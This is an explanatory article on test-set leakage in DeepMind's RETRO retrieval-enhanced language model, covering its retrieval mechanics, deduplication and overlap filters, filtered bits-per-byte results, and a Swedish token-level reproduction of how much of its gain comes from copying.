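# Test-set leakage and copying in RETRO, the retrieval-enhanced transformer

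## How RETRO retrieves text, and how test text can leak into it

RETRO, the Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, is a language model that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in December 2021. Language models predict text a small piece at a time. Unlike most of them, RETRO searches a very large text database as it goes and uses the passages it finds to help it predict. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) proposed this as an alternative to making models larger in order to improve them, since the database could hold some of what a model would otherwise have to store in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Another benefit, according to the paper, is that a person can look up the passages behind a prediction.

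RETRO predicted test text much better than a similar model without retrieval. But its retrieval database contained some of that text, or something very close to it, and a model can easily continue a passage when it can retrieve the rest. Several groups have since run experiments to find out how much of RETRO's measured advantage comes from this overlap.

### Loss, perplexity and bits-per-byte

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

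$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. To score a model, researchers run it on text kept out of training and record the probability it gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. It is zero if the model was always certain and right, and it grows as the probabilities fall. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model did about as well as one that always split its probability evenly among ten tokens, including the correct one.

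Bits-per-byte divides by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest for compact language models, describes it in terms of compression: it is the number of bits per byte that a coding scheme built on the model's predictions would need to store the text. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large public text collection of that name, gives the conversion:

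$$\text{bits-per-byte}=\frac{L_T}{L_B}\cdot\frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

$L_T$ is the length of the text in tokens, $L_B$ is its length in bytes, and $\ell$ is the loss. GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces 0.29335 tokens per byte on the Pile. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of $e^2\approx 7.39$. It is also $2/\ln 2\approx 2.885$ bits per token, or $2.885\times 0.29335\approx 0.846$ bits-per-byte on the Pile. Lower is better for loss, perplexity and bits-per-byte.

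All of these are averages, so they can't distinguish a large improvement on a few tokens from a slight improvement on all of them. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 on each of 100 tokens, and retrieval lowers the loss to 0.1 on ten of them and leaves the other ninety unchanged. The average drops to 1.81, an improvement of almost 10 percent, just as it would if the loss on every token fell to 1.81.

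Bits-per-byte is not quite independent of the tokenizer, though Borgeaud and colleagues preferred it to loss because they shared the common belief that it is. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, considered untrained models that give every token the same probability. A measure independent of the tokenizer should score them all equally, but on English web text bits-per-byte favours the one with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The effect on RETRO's results seems limited, because comparing the same model with and without retrieval involves only one tokenizer. The problem remains in comparisons with other laboratories' models.

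### From a chunk of text to its neighbours

RETRO handles text in chunks of 64 tokens. Before training, a program cuts the database documents into chunks of this size and runs each one through BERT, an older neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). Similar texts tend to get similar vectors. The average of BERT's vectors over a chunk $N$ is the search key for that chunk. The database stores $N$ under this key, together with its continuation $F$, the 64 tokens that followed $N$ in the original document.

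BERT stays frozen while RETRO is trained, because any change to BERT would mean computing billions of keys again.

To look something up, RETRO runs a chunk $C$ of its own input through the same BERT and searches for the keys at the smallest distance:

$$d(C,N)=\lVert \mathrm{BERT}(C)-\mathrm{BERT}(N)\rVert_2^2$$

RETRO uses dense retrieval, which searches by distance between vectors rather than by shared words. The search is approximate, and a query over the full database takes about 10 milliseconds. Each query returns the $k$ nearest neighbours with their continuations, which Borgeaud and colleagues write as $\mathrm{Ret}(C)=([N^1,F^1],\dots,[N^k,F^k])$. They trained with $k=2$ and often tested with a larger $k$.

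What RETRO finds for one chunk helps it predict the next. It can't help with the same chunk, because the search needs all 64 tokens of the query, and by the time those are available there is nothing left in the chunk to predict. The log-likelihood of a text $X$ (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it) is therefore

$$L(X\mid\theta,\mathcal D)=\sum_{u=1}^{l}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_\theta\Big(x_{(u-1)m+i}\;\Big|\;(x_j)_{j<(u-1)m+i},\;(\mathrm{Ret}_{\mathcal D}(C_{u'}))_{u'<u}\Big)$$

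The outer sum runs over the $l$ chunks of the text and the inner sum over the $m=64$ tokens of each chunk, so $x_{(u-1)m+i}$ is the $i$-th token of chunk $u$. $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\mathcal D$ is the database. $\ell_\theta$ is the log-probability of a single token, unlike the $\ell$ above, which was an average loss. The prediction may use only what is to the right of the bar, which is all earlier tokens and the passages retrieved for all earlier chunks. Predictions in the first chunk therefore use no retrieved passages.

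### How the retrieved passages enter the prediction

RETRO is a Transformer, the standard neural-network design for language models. A Transformer represents each position in the text as a vector, which each layer updates. Self-attention layers update the vector using earlier positions in the same text. RETRO adds a chunked cross-attention layer to roughly every third block of the network, which updates the vector using retrieved text.

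First a small two-layer network, the encoder, turns the neighbours of chunk $u$ and their continuations into vectors. Stacked up, they form a matrix $E_u$ with one row per retrieved token. The cross-attention layer then applies

$$\mathrm{CCA}(H,E)_{um+i-1}=\mathrm{CA}(h_{um+i-1},E_u),\qquad \mathrm{CA}(h,Y)=\mathrm{softmax}(YKQ^{T}h)\,YV$$

$H$ is the collection of vectors for the whole text, $h_{um+i-1}$ is the vector at position $um+i-1$, and $E$ is the collection of matrices $E_u$ for all chunks. $Y$ stands for whichever $E_u$ applies, and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The product $YKQ^{T}h$ gives each retrieved token a score for how well it suits the current position. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the average of the rows of $YV$, weighted by these values. If nearly all the weight is on one retrieved token, the output is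 mostly information about that token, so the layer can copy a retrieved word.

The index is $um+i-1$ rather than $um+i$ because the vector at position 64, the last in chunk 1, predicts token 65. That position is therefore the first that needs chunk 1's neighbours.

A text of 2,048 tokens, the length Borgeaud and colleagues used, makes 32 chunks, and goes through like this:

| Chunk to predict | Tokens | Retrieved text available |
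|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64 | none |
| 2 | 65–128 | neighbours of chunk 1 |
| 3 | 129–192 | neighbours of chunk 2; those of chunk 1 indirectly |
| 32 | 1,985–2,048 | neighbours of chunk 31; those of chunks 1–30 indirectly |

"Indirectly" means through self-attention, which gives later positions access to the database information already in chunk 2's vectors. Each neighbour and its continuation total 128 tokens, so a lookup that returns two neighbours supplies 256. Over the whole text, 31 lookups affect the score. The full model is called RETRO[ON]. Leaving out its cross-attention layers gives RETRO[OFF], an ordinary language model with the same remaining weights.

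The continuation of a retrieved passage, $F$, improves the model's predictions more than the first half, $N$. Borgeaud and colleagues trained variants of a small RETRO and tested them on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. The score was 0.987 bits-per-byte without retrieval, 0.950 with $N$ alone, 0.895 with $F$ alone, and 0.822 with both. So $F$ on its own brings 56 percent of the full gain and $N$ on its own 22 percent. One would expect this result whether the model copies from $F$ or $F$ merely mentions the names and topics that tend to come up next.

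### The size of the system and the claim of 2021

The largest RETRO model has 7.5 billion parameters. Its text comes from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of over 5 trillion tokens of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia and code. The model searched a database of 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion at test time. In their ICML 2022 slides, Borgeaud and colleagues say the test-time database has about 30 billion keys and is 700 times the size of the Wikipedia databases used in earlier work.

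The size of the retrieval database mattered a lot. On C4, the 7.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 bits-per-byte both without retrieval and with a database of 4 billion tokens. Its score improved to 0.75 with 180 billion tokens and to 0.66 with the full database. A bigger database offers better matches of every sort, including near-copies of the test text.

The main claim for RETRO in 2021 was that it performed comparably to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on the Pile with 25 times fewer parameters. In the announcement accompanying the paper, Borgeaud and colleagues reported that RETRO beat Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs, on 10 of 16 parts of the Pile, and DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher on 9. These comparisons cover only large models of that time.

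Compared with DeepMind's baseline of similar size, RETRO improved the score on GitHub code from 0.420 to 0.199 and on old books from Project Gutenberg from 0.803 to 0.400, but it gained almost nothing on mathematics exercises and chat logs. This pattern is a little suspicious because code and out-of-copyright books often circulate in many identical copies. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher and MassiveText, reports that DeepMind removed duplicate documents from every part of MassiveText except Wikipedia and GitHub. It also warns that the Pile's test sets came out after Gopher's training and may have leaked into the training data.

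### Why leakage helps RETRO more than an ordinary model

Leakage is the presence of test text, whole or in part, in the training data or the retrieval database. It is a problem for every language model, but a model without retrieval can benefit from a leaked passage only if training stored enough of it in the parameters. Training does store some text this way. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito et al., 2021) found that over 1 percent of what models write without a prompt is verbatim training text. Still, a model's parameters take up far less space than its training data, so they can't store most passages word for word.

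RETRO can receive leaked test text through its database, even if it hasn't memorised that text. If test chunk $u$ also occurs in the database as some chunk $N$, the search will very likely find it, since identical text gets an identical key. The stored continuation $F$ may then be test chunk $u+1$, which RETRO receives just as it has to predict that chunk. The passage need not have been in the training text. Borgeaud and colleagues trained RETRO on about 419 billion tokens and tested it with a database of 1.75 trillion, so it had never trained on at least three quarters of the text it could retrieve.

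Borgeaud and colleagues tested a single trained RETRO on Wikitext103, a standard test made of Wikipedia articles, and changed only the database it searched. Its test perplexity was 18.97 with Wikipedia as the database and 3.92 with all of MassiveText. Roughly, the probability it gave the right token rose from 1 in 19 to 1 in 4. They attributed part of this improvement to copies of the test text that their filters had missed.

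Newer systems have the same weakness. AI research agents, which are language models that search the web as they work, can come across the answers to a test while taking it. This is now called *search-time contamination*, and *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that it may account for part of these agents' improved scores.

Overlap and copying are both distinct from leakage. Overlap is the number of tokens, usually in one consecutive run, that a test passage and a retrieved passage share. The model copies when it raises the probability of a token because that token comes next in a retrieved passage that matches the text so far. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) use the term "copy mode" in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. Overlap can occur without copying. For example, if a test passage and a retrieved passage both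 contain "the United States of America", any decent language model will predict "America" even without the retrieved passage.

### What the filters catch, and what passes

Borgeaud and colleagues took three precautions against leakage and copying. They removed every training document that closely resembled a validation or test document. They took the Wikitext103 validation and test articles out of their Wikipedia data. They also stopped the search from returning neighbours from the query's own document. Without this last rule, chunk $u$ of a training text could retrieve itself, with chunk $u+1$ attached as the continuation, and the model would learn little except to copy.

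For the first precaution they needed a measure of resemblance. A 13-gram is a run of 13 consecutive tokens. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of all 13-grams in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is the number of 13-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. Identical documents score 1 and unrelated ones 0. The limit was 0.8: a training document at or above it had to go. Comparing all pairs in full would take far too long, so Borgeaud and colleagues estimated the similarity with MinHash, a method that turns each 13-gram into a number by a fixed rule and compares only a small selection of those numbers per document. *SEDD* (2025), which describes faster software for the job, still treats MinHash as the standard approach.

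The weak spot is that this compares whole documents, while RETRO retrieves chunks. Take a test article of 1,000 tokens that quotes 200 tokens from a famous speech. Somewhere in the database is a blog post of 3,000 tokens, on a different subject, with the same quotation. Assume that no 13-gram repeats within either document and that they share nothing else. The article has 988 13-grams, the post has 2,988, and the quotation accounts for 188 of them in both. So

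$$J=\frac{188}{988+2988-188}\approx 0.05$$

The post is far below the limit of 0.8, so it isn't removed. The second precaution doesn't apply because the post isn't a Wikitext103 article. The search can also return it, because it isn't the document that the query comes from. The 200 quoted tokens include at least two complete chunks of the test article. When RETRO reaches the first of these, it can find the same words in the blog post, followed by the rest of the quotation. If the chunk boundaries fall in the same places, $F$ is exactly the next test chunk. Otherwise, the best-matching neighbour and its continuation still contain at least half of that chunk.

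The filter can miss complete copies as well as quotations. By the same calculation, a page of 1,300 tokens that contains the whole 1,000-token article (plus a menu and some comments, for example) has a similarity of only 0.77, so it is not removed. Small edits also lower the similarity, because changing one token alters up to 13 of the 13-grams. If one token in every hundred is changed, two otherwise identical documents also have a similarity of 0.77.

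Borgeaud and colleagues show an example of this leakage in the Wikitext103 article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe. RETRO retrieved neighbours from C4 that contain the article's second and third chunks almost word for word, with differences in formatting such as spaces around brackets. The loss on those chunks drops dramatically. The article had been removed from the Wikipedia data, but copies remained elsewhere on the web. The researchers don't say why the similarity filter missed these copies, though small formatting differences are a plausible reason.

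Such duplication is not rare in web text. Although the makers of C4 had already removed repeated paragraphs, Lee and colleagues found that 4.6 percent of its validation examples had a near-duplicate in the training set. For RealNews, a collection of news articles, the figure was 14.35 percent. One 61-word sentence appeared 61,036 times in C4's training set and 61 times in its validation set. Lee and colleagues also wrote a second tool that finds any shared run of 50 tokens, however different the surrounding documents are, which would have caught the blog post. RETRO's similarity filter compared only whole documents. However, Borgeaud and colleagues measured overlap chunk by chunk when they evaluated the model, because they thought RETRO might benefit more easily from leakage, and they reported that retrieval still helped where there was little overlap.

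## Scoring the model on test passages with little overlap

To find out how much of RETRO's advantage over the baseline came from leakage, Borgeaud and colleagues measured how closely each test chunk matched the training data. They then scored both models again on only the chunks that matched poorly, leaving the database unchanged. If leaked passages explained all of RETRO's advantage, it should disappear on those chunks.

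### Filtered bits-per-byte

The method works for any language model, because it needs only RETRO's frozen BERT search and not RETRO itself. For each test chunk $C$, the search finds the 10 nearest neighbours in the training data, each up to 128 tokens long. A program then looks for the longest run of consecutive tokens that occurs both in $C$ and in one of these neighbours. If that run has $s$ tokens, the overlap of a full chunk is

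$$r(C)=\frac{s}{64}$$

Overlap ranges from 0, when the chunk and its neighbours have no token in common, to 1, when one of the neighbours contains the whole chunk. Measuring overlap can catch cases that the document filter let through, such as the speech quoted in an unrelated blog post.

Filtered bits-per-byte uses only the chunks whose overlap is at or below a limit $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{bpb}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_{C\in\mathcal C_\alpha} b(C)}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal C_\alpha} n(C)},\qquad \mathcal C_\alpha=\{C: r(C)\le\alpha\}$$

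Here $b(C)$ is the number of bits the model needs to encode the chunk $C$ (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the chunk's tokens), and $n(C)$ is the chunk's length in bytes. With $\alpha=1$, the formula includes every chunk and gives the ordinary score.

Take three chunks of 250 bytes each. The numbers are invented.

| Chunk | Longest shared run | Overlap | Baseline | RETRO | Bits saved |
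|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 tokens | 9% | 200 bits | 194 bits | 6 |
| 2 | 20 tokens | 31% | 190 bits | 170 bits | 20 |
| 3 | 60 tokens | 94% | 180 bits | 40 bits | 140 |

On all three chunks, the baseline needs 570 bits for 750 bytes (0.76 bits per byte) and RETRO needs 404 (0.54), a gain of 29 percent. An overlap limit of 50 percent excludes chunk 3, and the gain drops to 7 percent. A limit of 12.5 percent leaves only chunk 1, where the baseline scores 0.80 and RETRO 0.776, a gain of 3 percent. RETRO is better on every chunk, but 140 of the 166 bits it saves come from chunk 3, which it could mostly copy.

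Plotting the score against $\alpha$ gives a curve for each model. In the example, both curves fall as $\alpha$ rises, and RETRO's falls much faster. Borgeaud and colleagues read the slope as a measure of how much a model exploits leakage, but it also reflects text that is both common and easy to predict. Licence notices and cookie warnings occur all over the web, so they have a high overlap, but any decent model can predict them without a retrieved copy. The difference between the two models' slopes is more informative than either slope alone.

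### The result at 12.5 percent

On C4 and Wikitext103, both RETRO and the baseline scored better when the limit allowed chunks with more overlap, and RETRO improved more. Borgeaud and colleagues attributed RETRO's larger improvement to its ability to copy from retrieved chunks. On Curation Corpus, a collection of news articles with summaries, RETRO's lead was about the same at every limit. Borgeaud and colleagues had expected this because the summaries were not in the training data.

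Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO also beat the baseline at every overlap limit they considered, down to 12.5 percent, or 8 tokens out of 64. (The paper's formula allows a run of exactly 8 tokens, although the main text has "less than 8".) They regarded this limit as low enough to rule out local leakage. From the remaining gain they inferred that RETRO can generalise in a non-trivial way, using both its parameters and its database, and they concluded that "only a modest fraction" of its gains comes from leakage. They found similar results on the Pile. In their 2022 slides, they reported that retrieval exploits leakage more than a standard language model does, but also improves predictions on held-out tokens.

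They don't put a number on the "modest fraction", and it can't be worked out from a win at 12.5 percent. RETRO also wins at 12.5 percent in the invented example, where it saves 6 bits on chunk 1, the chunk with little overlap. If it had saved only 6 bits on every chunk, it would have saved 18 bits in total instead of 166. The other 148 bits, or 89 percent of the gain, come from its larger savings on the other two chunks. A model can therefore pass this test even if most of its advantage comes from overlap. Estimating the fraction requires comparing the gain on clean text with the gain on all the text.

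### Leaky and clean test sets

The scores on whole test sets give a rough idea. Borgeaud and colleagues counted how many chunks of each test set overlapped with the training data, and by how much. They found overlapping chunks in Wikitext103 and some slight overlap in C4. Curation Corpus and a set of Wikipedia articles from September 2021 had almost none. These are the scores of the largest model:

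| Test set | Leakage | Baseline | RETRO[ON] | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext103 (perplexity) | clear | 10.65 | 2.22 | 66% |
| C4 (bits-per-byte) | some | 0.78 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Wikipedia, September 2021 (bits-per-byte) | almost none | 0.65 | 0.61 | 6% |
| Curation Corpus (bits-per-byte) | almost none | 0.52 | 0.50 | 4% |

The last column makes the rows comparable. The two perplexities correspond to losses of 2.37 without retrieval and 0.80 with it. For the same text and tokenizer, loss and bits-per-byte always fall by the same percentage.

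The gains are larger where there is more leakage. If the 6 percent gain on the September articles is typical of what retrieval does for clean text, gains of that kind would make up about 40 percent of the improvement on C4 but only 9 percent of the improvement on Wikitext103. By this estimate, "only a modest fraction" is badly wrong for Wikitext103 and doubtful for C4.

But the test sets differ in more than leakage. In Curation Corpus, the model receives a news article, followed by the string "TL;DR:" and a summary, and is scored only on the summary. A good summary contains nothing that isn't in the article, so retrieval can add little, even from a perfect database. The small gain on Curation Corpus is therefore weak evidence against RETRO. The gain is also hard to measure because scores are rounded to two decimals. RETRO[OFF] scored 0.51, halfway between the two figures in the table.

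There is also reason to doubt that leaked pages explain the whole gain on C4. Retrieval can reduce the loss on a leaked chunk to zero at best. If RETRO gained nothing on other text, a 15 percent reduction would require leaked chunks to account for at least 15 percent of the original loss. Lee and colleagues found that only 4.6 percent of C4's validation examples had a near-duplicate in its training set. If those examples are about as long and as hard as the rest, perfect copying from the duplicates would explain less than a third of RETRO's gain. RETRO's database is ten times the size of C4, so it may well contain more copies. If it doesn't, the rest of the gain must come from shorter overlaps or from something other than copying.

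### What a larger database adds

For the Wikitext103 experiment with different databases, Borgeaud and colleagues used a separate model. They first trained an ordinary Transformer only on Wikitext103's training articles, which is why its perplexity is so much higher than the 10.65 above. They then froze its weights, added RETRO's retrieval layers, and trained only those layers, with Wikipedia as the database. At test time the model received 10 neighbours for each chunk.

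| Database | Tokens | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 21.53 | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.46 | 18.97 |
| 1% of MassiveText | 18 billion | 18.92 | 20.33 |
| C4 | 174 billion | 12.87 | 10.23 |
| 10% of MassiveText | 179 billion | 13.54 | 14.95 |
| all of MassiveText | 1,792 billion | 3.21 | 3.92 |

Retrieving from Wikipedia reduces the loss on the validation articles by 5 percent, and retrieving from all of MassiveText reduces it by 62 percent. With Wikipedia as the database, RETRO did about as well as kNN-LM, which scored 18.52 on the same articles. kNN-LM is an older method that looks up similar contexts and raises the probability of the tokens that followed them. It cannot reason about what it retrieves, so the similar result gives no sign that RETRO did anything more sophisticated than copying, though it doesn't prove that RETRO was only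 copying.

In the C4 row, the test articles are clearly easier to predict than the validation articles, although they are harder without retrieval and with every other database. C4 probably contains copies of more of the test articles, or more complete copies. If so, much of the improvement depends on which pages the database happens to include.

The 425-million-parameter RETRO improved on the C4 test set as its database grew. The baseline scored 0.92 bits-per-byte. With 36 billion tokens to search, RETRO scored 0.90, a gain of about 2 percent. It scored 0.87 with 360 billion tokens, 0.83 with 900 billion, and 0.77 with the full database. In the 2021 announcement, Borgeaud and colleagues described the improvement as continuous up to 2 trillion tokens and didn't mention leakage.

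Either more knowledge or more leakage would produce such a curve. Suppose the full database contains only one near-copy of a test article. A random tenth of the database has a 10 percent chance of containing that copy, and a random half a 50 percent chance. The same is true of a useful fact that appears on only one page. In either case, the expected gain grows in proportion to the size of the database.

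On C4, the score keeps improving as the database grows, by about 0.07 per additional trillion tokens between 360 billion and the full 1.75 trillion. If the benefit came mainly from common knowledge, the curve should flatten, because a small database also contains common facts. RETRO therefore seems to benefit from rare pages, but the curve alone isn't enough to tell whether those pages help because they contain rare facts or because they contain copies of the test text.

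### What passes the filter

The overlap filter was meant to show whether RETRO's gains come from copying, but it keeps or drops whole chunks, so a chunk that passes can still contain 8 tokens in a row that the model could copy. In the invented example, RETRO could have saved its 6 bits on chunk 1 by doubling the probability of each of the 6 shared tokens, or by raising the probability of all 64 tokens by about 7 percent. The filtered score is the same in both cases, although the first looks like copying and the second like a better grasp of the subject.

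Norlund and colleagues object to the 8-token threshold for this reason. In 2023, they compared losses token by token and found that almost all of the gain was on tokens that overlap with a retrieved passage, and that even a short overlap could reduce the loss considerably.

The filter also counts only the longest shared run. If a neighbour copies the test chunk but changes every eighth token, the two agree on 56 of 64 tokens. Their longest shared run is only 7 tokens, so the overlap is 11 percent and the chunk passes. Real texts don't differ so regularly, but pages written from a template can come close. For example, two articles about small towns may have the same sentences with different names and population figures.

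Paraphrases are a problem for any method that looks for identical runs of text, and such methods are still in use. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a search for leaked test questions by shared runs of 8 tokens, and warns that this won't find paraphrased or translated questions. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that tolerates changed words, and lists 36 cases of possible contamination that only this looser search flagged.

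*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many reworded test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, even though its developers worked hard to remove duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on reworded items raised accuracy on a reasoning test called MuSR by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control test stayed flat. These results concern training data rather than a retrieval database, but a paraphrase would also get through RETRO's 12.5 percent filter. This would be leakage without much copying, because a paraphrase contains the content of the next chunk but not its exact words.

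Another difficulty is that the filter compares a test chunk with its own neighbours, whereas RETRO predicts the chunk using the previous chunk's neighbours. This hardly matters for a complete copy of the document, because both searches should find it, but it can matter for shorter overlaps. Suppose chunk 5 of a test article includes a 15-token sentence from a press release. The search for chunk 4 finds the press release, with that sentence in the continuation. The search for chunk 5 finds ten other documents, none of which shares more than 5 tokens with the chunk. Chunk 5 therefore passes the filter, although RETRO could copy the sentence.

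The filter can also make the opposite error. If chunk 5's own neighbours contain a long matching run but chunk 4's neighbours don't, the filter drops a chunk on which RETRO had nothing to copy, and any real gain there isn't counted. Borgeaud and colleagues wanted a measure that they could apply to every language model, including a baseline that receives no passages, so their choice makes sense for comparing exposure to the training data but is less suitable for ruling out copying.

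Filtering the retrieved passages instead of the test text avoids some of these problems and leaves the test text unchanged. Shao, He and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, using Meta's language model Llama 2 and a database of 1.4 trillion tokens. In their strictest setting, they discarded any retrieved document that shared a run of 8 words with the text the model had to predict. Retrieval still helped a little with language modelling, but most of its benefit disappeared, which suggested to them that the benefit came mainly from shared wording.

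Shao and colleagues also found that a limit on document similarity, the only such limit RETRO had, was not enough to remove near-identical documents, so they added a second rule against shared runs of 32 words. Their experiment supports RETRO's findings that overlap matters a lot and that some of the gain from retrieval remains without it, but not the claim that overlap accounts for only a modest part of the gain. Llama 2 received the passages in its prompt rather than through cross-attention layers, so the proportions may differ for RETRO.

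### Articles written after the database

The strongest evidence for Borgeaud and colleagues is the gain on the September 2021 articles, which doesn't depend on the choice of overlap limit. They chose 23 Wikipedia articles added or heavily edited that month, several months after they had collected their training and retrieval data. The subjects include Hurricane Ida, the tennis player Emma Raducanu and the protests in Afghanistan. They used the overlap measure to find and exclude articles that relied heavily on template text. This makes the test harder for RETRO, which could have copied such text from older articles.

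RETRO improved on the baseline at all four model sizes:

| Model size | Baseline | RETRO[OFF] | RETRO[ON] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 million | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 425 million | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 7.5 billion | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

(The sizes are RETRO's, and the baselines are slightly smaller.) With retrieval off, RETRO is no better than the baseline, so the improvement must come from the retrieved passages. The improvement on new articles is large enough to be useful, since it would be hard to get without retrieval or a much bigger model. The 1.5-billion-parameter RETRO scores 0.66 on them, almost as good as the 0.65 of a baseline nearly five times its size. Retrieval helps more on C4, where the smallest RETRO scores 0.82 and beats a baseline with 1.3 billion parameters, which scores 0.84.

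The September articles may understate how much retrieval helps with ordinary text, because the database predates that month and RETRO could retrieve only background on its events. Borgeaud and colleagues give examples in which this background helped without a leaked copy of the article. In the article on the 2021 All-Ireland football final, RETRO predicted the team name "Tyrone" better because the name occurred in a retrieved passage. Retrieved passages also helped it predict the dates "25 August to 6 September 2020" in the article on the Tokyo Paralympics and the name of a magazine in an article on a new novel.

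Twenty-three articles are still a small sample, and all of them come from one website with a uniform style. The agreement between the four models adds little evidence, because they were all tested on the same articles. "Heavily edited" articles can also keep sentences from before September, which may be in the database, although this was probably rare, judging by the overlap counts.

A more serious limitation is that the set excludes leakage but not copying. The Paralympics dates are a run of six words in a retrieved passage. Once the first word or two match, RETRO can get the rest by continuing the passage, just as it would with a leaked page. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that their filter can separate the gains from such facts from the gains due to leakage. It may do so roughly, but a chunk whose longest overlap is a copied date falls within the 12.5 percent limit, so its entire gain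 counts as evidence of generalisation.

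## Finding which tokens improve: the Swedish reproduction

The overlap filter keeps or drops whole chunks, so it can't show which of a chunk's 64 tokens RETRO predicts better. In 2023 Norlund and colleagues, from three Swedish universities and the company Recorded Future, compared losses token by token. They hypothesised that the gain on low-overlap chunks comes entirely from tokens that also occur in a retrieved passage. If so, they argued, the gain Borgeaud and colleagues found at the 12.5 percent limit is not evidence that RETRO generalises from the text it retrieves.

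### A smaller RETRO trained on open data

DeepMind had not released RETRO's code or its training text, MassiveText, so Norlund and colleagues wrote their own version of the 425-million-parameter model and put together a substitute dataset. They made two changes to the design. They replaced BERT with Sentence-BERT for the search keys, because it is a smaller network whose shorter vectors take up less disk space. They also adopted the position encoding of T5, a Google language model, which uses a learned number for each distance between two tokens.

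The text came from four parts of the Pile and from RealNews, about 36 million training documents in all:

| Source | Training tokens | Validation tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 16.7 billion | 56.0 million |
| Books (Books3) | 12.2 billion | 46.5 million |
| Code (GitHub) | 11.4 billion | 37.7 million |
| News (RealNews) | 8.0 billion | 14.5 million |
| Wikipedia | 3.8 billion | 13.3 million |
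| Total | 52.2 billion | 168.0 million |

They trained the model for 140,000 steps, each with 16 sequences of at most 1,024 tokens. This covered only about 6 percent of the training documents, not counting retrieved passages. The model received two neighbours for every chunk in both training and validation. These came from the training text during training and from the training and validation text together during validation, but never from the query's own document. The validation text adds only 0.3 percent to the database, but including it means that the search can return a near-copy of a validation document from either set.

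Norlund and colleagues ran the trained model with retrieval (RETRO[ON]) and without it (RETRO[OFF]). Retrieval reduced the loss in every category, and by 11 percent over the whole validation set. It reduced the loss most on GitHub (42 percent) and least on Wikipedia (3 percent). One would expect this order if repeated text matters a lot, since code exists in many copies and Wikipedia normally has one article per subject.

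### Sorting tokens by overlap

To find out where the reduction comes from, Norlund and colleagues sorted the validation tokens into buckets called $\Phi(n)$. A token's bucket depends on how many tokens in a row, counting back from the token itself, also occur in a retrieved passage:

$$x_i\in\Phi(n)\iff n=\max\{k:\ x_{i-k+1},\dots,x_i \text{ occurs in a passage in } \mathrm{Ret}(C_{c(i)-1})\}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of the chunk that contains token $x_i$, so $\mathrm{Ret}(C_{c(i)-1})$ is the set of neighbours and continuations retrieved for the previous chunk, which RETRO receives when it predicts $x_i$. (The overlap filter used the neighbours of the chunk itself.) If $x_i$ doesn't occur in the passages RETRO receives, $n$ is 0. All tokens in the first chunk of a sequence belong to $\Phi(0)$, because no chunk precedes it. $n$ is at most 128, the length of a neighbour with its continuation.

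Take an invented example in which every word is one token and capital letters don't matter. RETRO has retrieved this passage for the previous chunk:

> The old bridge in Harwick closed in 1987 after a flood damaged two of its arches.

The text it has to predict is:

> Engineers closed the old bridge after a flood damaged its arches in 1987.

The words fall into these buckets:

| Bucket | Words | Longest match ending in the word |
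|---|---|---|
| Φ(0) | Engineers | none |
| Φ(1) | closed, the, after, its, in | the word alone |
| Φ(2) | old, a, arches, 1987 | "the old", "after a", "its arches", "in 1987" |
| Φ(3) | bridge, flood | "the old bridge", "after a flood" |
| Φ(4) | damaged | "after a flood damaged" |

"Damaged" is in $\Phi(4)$ because the passage contains "after a flood damaged" but not "bridge after a flood damaged". Twelve of the sentence's thirteen words overlap with the passage, but the longest shared run is four words. A chunk made of such sentences would easily pass the 12.5 percent filter.

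### Where the loss falls

With retrieval on, the average loss drops steeply as $n$ rises. In $\Phi(5)$ it is 6 percent of the loss in $\Phi(0)$. If the loss were 3 in $\Phi(0)$, it would be 0.18 in $\Phi(5)$, and the probability of the right token would be about 5 percent in $\Phi(0)$ and about 84 percent in $\Phi(5)$. Norlund and colleagues took this as a sign that RETRO enters "copy mode" when the preceding tokens match a neighbour.

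Part of this drop would occur without retrieval, because the last word of a shared run is often easy to guess. $\Phi(0)$ also includes the opening chunk of every sequence, where the model has little earlier text to go on. The comparison that matters is therefore between the same token's loss with retrieval off and on:

$$\Delta L_i=L_i^{\mathrm{OFF}}-L_i^{\mathrm{ON}}$$

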